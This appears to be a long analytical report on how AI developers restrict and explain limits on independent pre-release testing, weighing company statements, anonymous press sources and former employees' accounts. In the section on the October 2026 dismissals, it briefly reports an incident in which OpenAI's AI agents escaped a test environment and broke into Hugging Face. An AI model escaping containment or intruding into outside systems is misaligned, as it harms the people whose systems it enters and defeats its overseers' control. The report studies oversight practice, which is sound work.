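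In its October 2026 post, Anthropic kept the first two reasons and gave compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly. Evaluators would see this material on the public's behalf and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic's reasons therefore now apply mainly to the evaluators' right to publish.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data and documents to help it estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to leave out. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could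 accelerate other AI developers".

That sentence could express a commercial concern or a safety concern. Helping other developers hurts Anthropic commercially, but it could also speed up the whole industry, which Anthropic considers dangerous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier".

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the basis of the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. White repeated that the material could accelerate other developers and added that it was "highly commercially sensitive". Anthropic also would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

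The letter settles part of the ambiguity, because in it Anthropic acknowledges to a named official that it had a commercial reason for a specific restriction. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would have released the material if doing so had no commercial cost and the only worry was speeding up the industry. The second statement confirms the first at most weakly, since the company probably drafted one from the other.

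Anthropic's treatment of another METR review is at least consistent with its explanation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that the company had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, and redacted nothing. Their review was critical, so a company that routinely used redaction to suppress bad news might have redacted some of it. The comparison is limited, though, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, without the deeper access announced in October, and may have had fewer trade secrets to leave out. They say their access was narrower because Anthropic had engaged them before the new terms.

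### How often developers give a reason

There appears to be no published count of how often developers explain why they limit outside testing. The statements above stand out, and they could give the impression that developers usually do. Two well-known scorecards of AI companies cover related questions.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models, and the average score was about 41. On the indicator closest to outside testing, a developer earns a point by naming its pre-release evaluators and disclosing any payments and the terms, such as who controls publication. It does not have to give reasons for those terms. OpenAI scored zero on this indicator because it named evaluators but left out the terms and payments, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*,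 the company's entry in the index.

The entry also gives a rough idea of how OpenAI handles secrecy in general. For 28 of the 34 indicators about how it built the model, the answer is "Not disclosed" with no reason given, though the form mostly didn't ask for one. But on the indicator about outside access to training data, the scorers were willing to consider a justification for withholding narrow parts of the data, and OpenAI offered none.

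The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey covers evaluators more directly. The published answers come from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. xAI reported that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. OpenAI and Zhipu AI answered five questions about the terms they gave evaluators, and the institute published their answers in full.

| Term | OpenAI | Zhipu AI | Reason given |
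|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access to the model | Helpful-only version | Safety filters off | None |
| Longest continuous access | More than two weeks | More than three weeks | None |
| Publication | Company approval for pre-release results | Varies; some reports subject to company review | None |
| Volume of queries | Above public limits, but capped | No limit | OpenAI: technical feasibility, in some cases |
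| Storage of test data | Deletion on request, if feasible | Asks the evaluator before keeping records | OpenAI: technical feasibility |

The answers are complete enough to code. This report counts a limit wherever a company's answer falls short of the most open option on the form, and a reason wherever the answer names any cause, however vague. OpenAI reported five limits and Zhipu three, excluding Zhipu's answer on storage, which leaves the choice to the evaluator. xAI's lack of outside testing is the ninth limit. The companies gave reasons for two of the nine, both reported by OpenAI.

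The result depends on how the answers are counted. An evaluator may stop early because it has finished, so one could drop the two answers about time, which gives two of seven. A stricter rule, requiring the company to say what made something infeasible, gives zero of nine. This is one survey of three companies, and the institute never asked them why they had set their limits. It shows how seldom these companies volunteered a reason, but it can't support an estimate for the industry.

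Elsewhere in its surveys, the Future of Life Institute did ask companies for explanations. Of the three answers below, only Zhipu's gave a reason. OpenAI and Zhipu both indicated that they had unpublished plans for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) under control, and the institute asked them to explain briefly why they hadn't published them. Zhipu replied that its models had not reached that level, and OpenAI linked to a page about its approach to safety. In a later survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies with a private whistleblowing policy for their rationale. Anthropic referred to its transparency website and said it expected to share more in the near future.

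"Confidential" is often a label for a refusal and should never count as a reason. Asked about its technical safety teams, Zhipu replied that the matter was "company confidential", while xAI said it had one team of three people and another of one. xAI evidently didn't consider this information too sensitive to release, and Zhipu didn't explain why its own was. OpenAI did give a reason for a choice in its own testing, though a reader could dispute it. It said it hadn't trained its model on dangerous tasks to see how harmful it could become, because it considered tests of helpful-only versions appropriate for a model whose weights it doesn't release.

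A better count would start from the 12 reports METR has written in partnership with developers. Researchers would list each limit a report mentions, then record whether anyone gave a reason and whether it came from the developer or was METR's own inference. This distinction matters because someone summarising a report can easily mistake an evaluator's guess about a motive for the developer's stated reason. Even this count would miss any reasons that were removed during publication review.

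### What silence is worth

When a developer gives no reason for limiting outside testing, its silence does not show that it is protecting profits or a launch date. That inference assumes that a company with a respectable security concern would mention it.

Testing this argument requires comparing how probable silence would be under each motive. In a hypothetical case, developers with a commercial motive leave nine limits in ten unexplained, and developers with a security motive leave eight in ten. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable silence is under the commercial motive than under the security one, is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1. A reader who had thought the two motives equally likely should now put the commercial one at 53%, a small change because silence was likely under both.

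Developers probably leave many limits unexplained, whatever the motive. Often nobody has asked for a reason. OpenAI's contract excerpts make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by them may need permission to describe a limit or the explanation it received. The employee who writes the system card may not know why a colleague in security or legal set a particular term. A security team may also withhold its reasons because a detailed account of what it fears would show attackers where to look.

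In other cases, the developer may have no reason to give because it never decided to limit testing. If OpenAI provides production-ready models by default, an evaluator who doesn't ask for more will get that version without anyone weighing the alternatives. The limits may even be accidental. Brundage and colleagues list obstacles such as very low caps on queries, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate earlier results. An evaluator can lose days to these problems, and the developer may never learn that they need explaining.

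Some developers have also stated commercial motives, which counts against the assumption that companies hide them. OpenAI cited competition in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity to a parliamentary committee in 2026. If developers are willing to admit commercial reasons, then a developer's not mentioning any is weak evidence that it has them.

Developers would more plausibly keep quiet about launch dates. None of their statements collected here gives a release schedule as the reason for a limit, although Charnock and colleagues note that longer tests can interfere with release schedules. A company might readily say that its staff are busy but be reluctant to say that it didn't want to postpone a launch. Silence may therefore be slight evidence of a schedule motive. But even if developers never admitted to that motive, and those with a security motive stayed silent eight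 times in ten, silence would be only 1.25 times as likely under a schedule motive as under a security motive. That would raise the probability of a schedule motive from 50% to about 56%, if the two motives were equally likely to begin with.

A developer's silence is more informative after someone has asked the right person a specific question. Suppose an evaluator asks in writing why it can't have the helpful-only model, and offers to keep the answer private. If a developer with a real security concern would fail to answer three times in ten, and one with a commercial motive nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio rises to three, and silence raises the probability of a commercial motive from 50% to 75%. These numbers are also invented, and a lost email or an overcautious lawyer would weaken the inference. Rules that required developers to give reasons would strengthen it. Without such a rule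 or a direct question, the accurate entry is "no reason found", with a note of where the reader looked and whether anyone had asked.

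## Weighing press reports that rely on unnamed sources

When a developer gives no reason for limiting outside testing, journalists often find one, usually from people who won't give their names. Those people may have good cause to stay anonymous, since employees risk their jobs and evaluators such as METR sign nondisclosure agreements. Sources who speak without permission can mention things that system cards leave out, but readers can't question them and have to rely on the reporter's description.

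It helps to note how many people spoke, what positions they held, and what they could have seen from those positions. A tester knows how many days she had, but usually not why, unless someone who set the deadline told her. An article may therefore have eight sources for a limit on testing and only one for the reason behind it.

Eight sources are stronger evidence than one only if they learned what they know independently. Suppose a person is three times as likely to complain if a company cut testing as if it didn't. Complaints from eight people who each saw a different test would raise that ratio to 3⁸, or about 6,600, but it would stay at three if all eight were repeating what the same colleague told them. Most articles fall somewhere between these cases, and readers can seldom tell where.

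### The Financial Times on OpenAI's testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for testing its newest models. According to the article's opening lines, reproduced in Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025), staff and outside groups had recently been given "just days" for evaluations, compared with several months previously. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing processes described the tests as less thorough. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3 and the earlier one as GPT-4, which had six months of testing.

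The newspaper's claims need different kinds of knowledge.

| Claim | Who made it | Could they have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had only days | People familiar with the testing | Yes, if they ran or scheduled tests |
| Dangerous abilities emerged two months into GPT-4's testing | Someone with knowledge of that work | Yes |
| OpenAI wanted o3 out faster because of demand | Someone involved in testing o3 | The hurry, yes; the reason, probably not |
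| OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI | Unnamed sources | Only if they helped set the launch date or heard from those who did |

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person involved with o3 as saying, "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". This explanation came from unnamed sources, not OpenAI. Anyone testing the model would have felt the hurry directly, but may have been guessing about demand.

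Even if the guess was right, it mixes schedule and commercial motives, since OpenAI may have cared about the launch date because customers were waiting or rivals were close. The sources didn't establish whether OpenAI would have allowed more time for testing without that competition.

The six-month baseline has some on-the-record support, since the Financial Times (2023) had earlier described GPT-4's outside testers as working over six months and named one of them, the chemist Andrew White. But testers may spend only a small part of that window testing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023) reports that another outside expert, Lauren Kahn, spent about ten hours directly testing the model. A long window still helps, because testers can think between sessions and come back with better questions.

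OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter. It said it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If this is true, readers do not need to assume a hidden motive to explain the shorter testing period.

The argument works well for standard tests, since software can put thousands of questions to a model and grade the answers much faster than people can. It works less well for outside evaluators, who may have to design new tests or follow up unexpected behaviour, because OpenAI's automation doesn't speed up the evaluators' own staff.

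It also doesn't answer another of the newspaper's criticisms. OpenAI had committed to training models further on specialist data to see whether they could then help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller and earlier model, includes a result from this kind of test for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Readers can check this in the report without relying on unnamed sources. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such tests and that it documents its methods openly.

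METR complained under its own name that it had relatively little time with o3, which supports the claim that testing was short. The complaint doesn't support the claim about competition, because METR gave no motive for the limited time. METR had about three weeks, so different testers evidently got different amounts of time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* covers the complaint and OpenAI's denial that it was compromising safety.

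The newspaper expected OpenAI to release o3 as early as the following week, and OpenAI did. The newspaper's sources evidently knew the schedule, but many people who know a launch date don't know why executives chose it.

### One report, many articles

Many outlets repeated the story within days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) credited the Financial Times and added no new sources. Editors would have run the story whether or not the eight people were right, so the repeats don't make their claims any more probable than the original interviews did.

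Repetition can also make a claim look firmer than it was. Unnamed people offered an opinion about OpenAI's motive, and three articles presented it as background fact. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), on Investing.com, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* both state without attribution that OpenAI was racing to maintain its competitive edge. Windows Central called the change in testing a "blatant attempt" to stay ahead.

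The description of the sources also changed in the retelling. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) and JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) both describe the eight sources as OpenAI staff or outside testers who had themselves been rushed. The opening lines of the newspaper's original article describe them only as familiar with the testing, which could also be true of a manager or a former employee. At least one person the newspaper cited had already left OpenAI.

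### The squeezed week for GPT-4o

A July 2024 Washington Post report offers better evidence of motive, although it concerns OpenAI's own tests rather than an outside evaluator's access. In the report, as republished in the Sun Journal, three unnamed people described pressure on members of OpenAI's safety team to rush a new testing procedure. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for the model, GPT-4o, and before testing began the company had invited employees to a launch party. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process," and the "we" suggests that the speaker took part.

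A representative of the team responsible for the tests, also unnamed, then confirmed the main facts. He said the tests took place in a single week, which he thought was sufficient, but he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team had agreed not to do it that way again. He was defending the company, so he had little reason to invent these admissions.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful. The representative supported the denial by saying that the team had held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said he had also agreed with executives in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

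The fallback plan shows that OpenAI took the tests seriously, and also how firmly it had fixed the launch date, since it was prepared to swap the model rather than delay. The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can plan a party and still postpone the launch.

These accounts make a schedule motive likely, because the safety team and its critics agreed that the launch date had compressed the work. They disagreed about whether the work was good enough, and no later account appears to have settled that. Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. If the Financial Times' sources were right about o3, some testers still weren't getting the extra time the following spring.

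B2B News' *Concerns over OpenAI's safety practices escalate* (2024) attributes the Washington Post's findings to "an anonymous source", leaving out two of the three critics and the representative who confirmed the short testing period. Someone who read only this account could easily have undervalued the Post's story.

### Politico on the UK institute

At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models. Only Google DeepMind had done so, according to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Politico based its reporting on OpenAI's and Meta's forthcoming models on four people close to the matter.

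Some of the explanations came from named executives. Jack Clark called such testing difficult to implement and told Politico that Anthropic was working with the institute on how it might be done. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

Unnamed people at the laboratories mentioned two other worries, that testing could leak intellectual property and that it could slow releases. Developers rarely cite launch schedules in their official statements, so anonymity may have let these people give a reason that companies avoid giving in public. But it is unclear how many people mentioned delays, or whether they were explaining their own company's decision or describing a general concern in the industry.

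In their quoted replies, the companies didn't dispute that they had made a commitment. Readers of the newsletter disputed this because nobody could find a published text in which the companies promised to submit their models. The Center then revised its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly. In a separate online discussion, one participant said that people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had privately told them that Politico was very wrong and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. Those people reportedly couldn't say more because information about unreleased models was secret. This account deserves little weight because it is anonymous hearsay.

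TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported much of the background. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed in 2023 to give the British government "early or priority access", but nobody had settled what that meant. British officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable intellectual property, which they had spent millions of dollars protecting from theft. They also feared that other governments would demand the same. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface.

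There had been a vague promise, and an early dispute had involved both security and commercial concerns. That dispute probably doesn't explain the lack of access in April 2024, because officials seem to have stopped seeking the model weights well before then.

Later tests also showed that the position was not permanent. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, two months after Politico's report, and OpenAI later did the same with o1. The AI Security Institute, under its earlier name, reported conducting "several pre-deployment tests". These tests are consistent with Politico's claim that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without one, but they weaken the Center's conclusion that the episode was a "strong signal" that companies can't be trusted to keep safety commitments when business interests conflict with them.

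Google moved the other way. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (TIME, August 2025) confirmed that Google DeepMind had not given the institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. Politico had described access in one month of 2024, which is a poor guide to what a company did a year later.

### Confirmation from someone else

The reporting on Anthropic's refusal to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its September 2026 launch illustrates independent confirmation. Anthropic gave no explanation at first, and other people offered their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* recounts that British officials feared American companies were turning protectionist, while an American lawyer blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong,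 2026) notes that the institute had been able to test the previous model, Mythos 5, even though that model was also restricted to selected American organisations.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, describes how the report was corroborated. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. Anthropic had already said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, and had mentioned coordination with the US government on wider access.

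This is much better evidence than many more articles repeating Politico would have been, because it comes from officials of two governments and a company document. In October 2026, The Straits Times published a Reuters story, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, which said the White House had withdrawn the request. It relied on a single report in the Telegraph, and neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately responded.

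The officials explained Washington's motive but not Anthropic's. Anthropic declined to comment, and Politico reported only that the company appeared to have agreed to the government's request. But Anthropic had shared earlier models with the institute, so the request was probably the deciding factor. Anyone who had concluded in early September that the motive was commercial or related to the schedule would probably have been wrong.

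### Who talks to reporters, and who can answer

People who are dissatisfied with their company's testing have more reason to contact a journalist than people who are content with it, and some complaints are more likely to reach the press than others. Suppose developers impose 50 limits on outside testing to meet launch dates and 50 to prevent theft. If staff tell reporters about 20 of the launch-date limits and five of the security ones, four-fifths of the resulting articles will be about launch dates. Even if every article is accurate, the coverage will exaggerate how common schedule motives are.

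Sources can also be sincerely wrong about a particular case. Everyone on a testing team knows the deadline, but a few people in another department may make a security judgement and pass on only the result. Testers who know the launch date but not the security reasons will tend to blame the launch date for limits on their work. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter, that details about safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company.

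The three critics who spoke to The Washington Post asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Others in their position presumably said nothing, so a lack of press reports is poor evidence that testers were satisfied.

Companies also find some accusations hard to answer. A developer that withheld a model because it had found a weakness in an evaluator's security might have to reveal the weakness to prove it. Companies also can't easily discuss unreleased models. But a company that can't explain why it limited testing can usually still say what the limit was. The number of days an evaluator had is seldom sensitive, and OpenAI published METR's figure for o3 within a week of the Financial Times report. OpenAI's representative also gave the Washington Post a detailed account of how the team had prepared to test GPT-4o. If a company answers a report of short testing only with general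 assurances about safety, readers can reasonably treat the short testing as undisputed and leave the motive open.

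## Weighing letters and whistleblower accounts from former employees

Former employees who sign their names are easier to check than unnamed sources in press reports, because readers can look up what job they held and when they left, and the company can answer them directly. A former researcher knows what her manager told her and which documents she sent to an evaluator, but she usually wasn't present when executives considered a request for more access, and most staff don't see the company lawyers' advice.

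Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on AI's risks, and that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what they could publish. Someone in his job could have observed both. He couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned, and only suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was unprepared for the technology it was building. His account is good evidence that the communications team had influence, but weaker evidence of what the team wanted, which may have been to protect OpenAI's reputation or to prevent careless claims.

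### The 2024 letter and the senators' questions

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes its central claim, that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". In the full text, which VentureBeat printed, the signatories add that the companies hold a great deal of non-public information about their systems' risks but have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. That term would cover private evaluators such as METR.

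An outside economist could also have claimed that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid oversight, so the signatories' jobs add little to the claim. The claim also can't explain a particular restriction, because the incentive is always present. OpenAI had much the same financial reasons to avoid oversight when it gave METR a week with GPT-4.5 as when it gave METR three weeks with GPT-5, so something else probably accounts for the difference. The claim may reasonably affect how suspicious a reader is initially, but it shouldn't count again as evidence in each new case.

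The signatories did have direct knowledge of the agreements that kept them quiet. A confidentiality agreement stops an employee from revealing non-public facts, while a non-disparagement agreement stops her from criticising the company, even over public facts. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticising the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* recounts that report and notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the company would change its standard exit paperwork. This part of the signatories' case is well supported, because the agreements were written down and OpenAI agreed to change them.

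Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness while offering few details. Their confidentiality agreements could explain this, but people with nothing specific to report might have written much the same letter. The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed.

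OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". In that reply, the company neither accepted nor disputed the claim about incentives.

Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, whether it planned to involve them in its testing and governance, and whether it would let US government agencies test its next foundation model before launch. They also asked OpenAI to confirm that it wouldn't enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other terms that could penalise employees for speaking out, such as the power to stop them selling their shares.

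The senators cited the Washington Post's report on the rushed tests of GPT-4o for their question about independent experts, and a Politico article for their question about government agencies. Their letter shows that the press reports had reached Congress, but it isn't independent evidence that the reports were right. The senators asked whether outside testing took place, not why OpenAI limited it, so the company could answer all three questions about testing truthfully without revealing a motive.

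Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote separately to Altman about OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers. They quoted his Senate testimony that it was vital for companies to meet safety requirements, including external testing before release. This testimony is a useful baseline for judging later restrictions on outside testing because Altman set the standard himself.

OpenAI told lawmakers that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreement bound both sides, according to NDTV. Altman added on social media that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next foundation model. After the change to non-disparagement agreements, most former staff could criticise OpenAI without risking their equity, but they still had to keep its secrets, so one would expect them to publish strong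 opinions with few supporting documents.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The first version of the article did not name them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Journal later used anonymous sources to identify them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

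According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

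On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's newest models to The Information, a news site, or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also gave separate accounts on social media.

Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

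Wang gave a different reason, saying OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, gives her explanation. OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. She said she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

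Balesni was working across companies on keeping AI models monitorable, meaning people can still follow what the models are doing and why. The three wrote that board members and executives had supported this work, that Balesni had checked in with his managers throughout, and that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni said on social media that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

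OpenAI gave TechCrunch an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three researchers and denied that OpenAI had fired them in retaliation. OpenAI said in a public statement on 9 October that the dismissals were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also claimed its investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed.

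| Claim | Basis | OpenAI's position | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told Korbak the cause was how he communicated with METR | First-hand, from a conversation | Has not said what it told him | Notes of the meeting or a written notice of dismissal |
| Korbak stayed within OpenAI's policies and norms | His own judgement | Disputes it in general terms | His messages to METR and dated copies of the rules |
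| OpenAI told Wang the cause was her access to an executive's email | First-hand | Has not said what it told her | Her dismissal record |
| Wang opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | First-hand | Says the three did more than they disclosed | Access logs, her request to IT, her message to the executive |
| Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing | First-hand | Disputes it in general terms | The shared files beside the originals, and his managers' replies |
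| OpenAI fired the three for putting safety first | Inference | Denies it | The investigators' report and executives' messages about the decision |
| OpenAI may use the firings to justify giving auditors less access | Prediction | Said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors | Auditors' terms from before and after October |

Wang's account is the easiest to check. She admits she had access and opened an email she shouldn't have seen, so the logs need to be checked only for how often she used the account and what she opened. One email followed by a prompt confession would look like an accident, while dozens of opened messages would support OpenAI.

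Dismissed employees have reputations to defend, so they are likely to leave out unhelpful facts. However, the three addressed their letter to bodies that could presumably ask for the records or question the managers it mentions. A specific falsehood would have been risky, so the specific claims are somewhat more credible than the general ones. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already asked OpenAI in September what role the Safety and Security Committee had in overseeing the Hugging Face investigation and in the work with independent auditors. If the committee was closely involved, its minutes might show what it expected staff to share.

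### What OpenAI denied

OpenAI denied firing the three researchers for raising concerns or speaking out. Korbak said OpenAI had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. Both statements could be true, because talking to an evaluator is different from criticising the company in public. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the researchers' allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them either for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers.

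The coverage differs on whether METR was connected to the dismissals. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the two. But OpenAI told TechCrunch that the misconduct went "beyond" sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that the sharing was part of its case. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, also reports that the violations included work involving an outside evaluator. The safest reading is that contact with an evaluator contributed to at least one of the dismissals, though OpenAI has not said how much it mattered.

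The two sides also disagree about the rules. OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies". The three wrote that the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented and that the company's policies "were being developed in real time". Dated copies of the policies would show whether a rule against Korbak's messages existed when he sent them. Even a clear written rule might not settle the matter if his managers had told him to ignore it in an emergency.

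OpenAI didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken. Employers have good reasons not to discuss former staff, such as privacy and the chance of a lawsuit. But naming a policy needn't reveal anything private, so the lack of a direct answer counts slightly against OpenAI. It would count for more if the three had formally agreed to let OpenAI publish their files and the company had still refused.

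### Breach, retaliation or both

OpenAI may have dismissed the three because they broke its rules on information, because it wanted to punish them, or for both reasons. If it had both reasons, a breach might be real but too minor for OpenAI to have fired a quieter employee over it. As with a restriction, the test for the main motive is whether OpenAI would have fired someone who had done the same things with the information but had never criticised the company or worked closely with METR.

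The public record is weak evidence either way. All three had posted about AI safety in September. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%, and Wang had warned about the danger of racing to build AI that improves itself. OpenAI fired them within weeks, as one would expect if it was retaliating. But other employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were speaking just as freely that month, and reporters named only these three as dismissed. On 11 September, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This suggests criticism alone wasn't enough to get someone fired, at least in mid-September.

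Comparing the three with their colleagues would help show why OpenAI dismissed them. Some staff may have posted equally blunt criticism without sharing anything sensitive, while others may have shared similar material with METR and said nothing in public. If OpenAI disciplined staff who shared material but not those who only criticised it, a genuine breach becomes more likely. If it dismissed only those who did both, retaliation probably played a part. OpenAI's personnel records would allow this comparison, but no outsider has published one.

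How common breaches are also matters. Suppose investigators searched the records of three employees whom the company had picked for some other reason. If one employee in ten has broken some rule on information, investigators would find breaches by all three only once in a thousand such searches (0.1³), so three confirmed breaches would suggest that the breaches had prompted the investigation. If eight in ten have, investigators would find breaches by all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the company could have chosen its targets first and found its grounds later. These figures are invented, and three breaches would be more likely if close colleagues share the same habits. But if policies really were changing week by week, breaches may have been easy to commit.

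The answer could also differ among the three, since OpenAI apparently gave Korbak and Wang unrelated reasons. One investigation may have found two separate breaches, or managers who wanted both people gone may have used whatever grounds were available. Knowing when the investigation began and what investigators were first told to look for would help distinguish these possibilities.

If Korbak's messages to METR were the cause, OpenAI's reason for objecting to them still matters. OpenAI would have had a security motive for dismissing him if the messages revealed an unrepaired weakness in its systems, while the motive might have been commercial if they revealed embarrassing mistakes. OpenAI also had its legal position to consider. The Washington Post reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. A company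 under investigation has an obvious reason to control what information gets out, but nothing public shows that the investigation influenced the dismissals.

Wang wrote that the three were not the first OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". In February, CNN (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation false.

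Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024 is a closer parallel. He had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, and had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security. By his account, the stated reason for his dismissal was that he had sent a planning document to outside researchers for comment. *OpenAI #8*, a blog post by thezvi, warns that this is only his side of the story, but adds that OpenAI hadn't responded after more than a week.

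These cases may reflect a pattern of retaliation, but a reader would hear of disputed dismissals even at a company that never retaliated, because employees who accept that they broke a rule seldom publish letters about it. To tell, one would need to know how many people with no history of raising concerns OpenAI fired for similar breaches.

### The fear of narrower access

The three wrote that OpenAI might use their firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving external auditors "much more limited access and scope". They could know how the work with METR had gone until then, but not what executives planned next. OpenAI did not end the work, since it named METR among its embedded assessors in November. The assessors' contracts can only partly show whether METR now has less access or a narrower scope than before.

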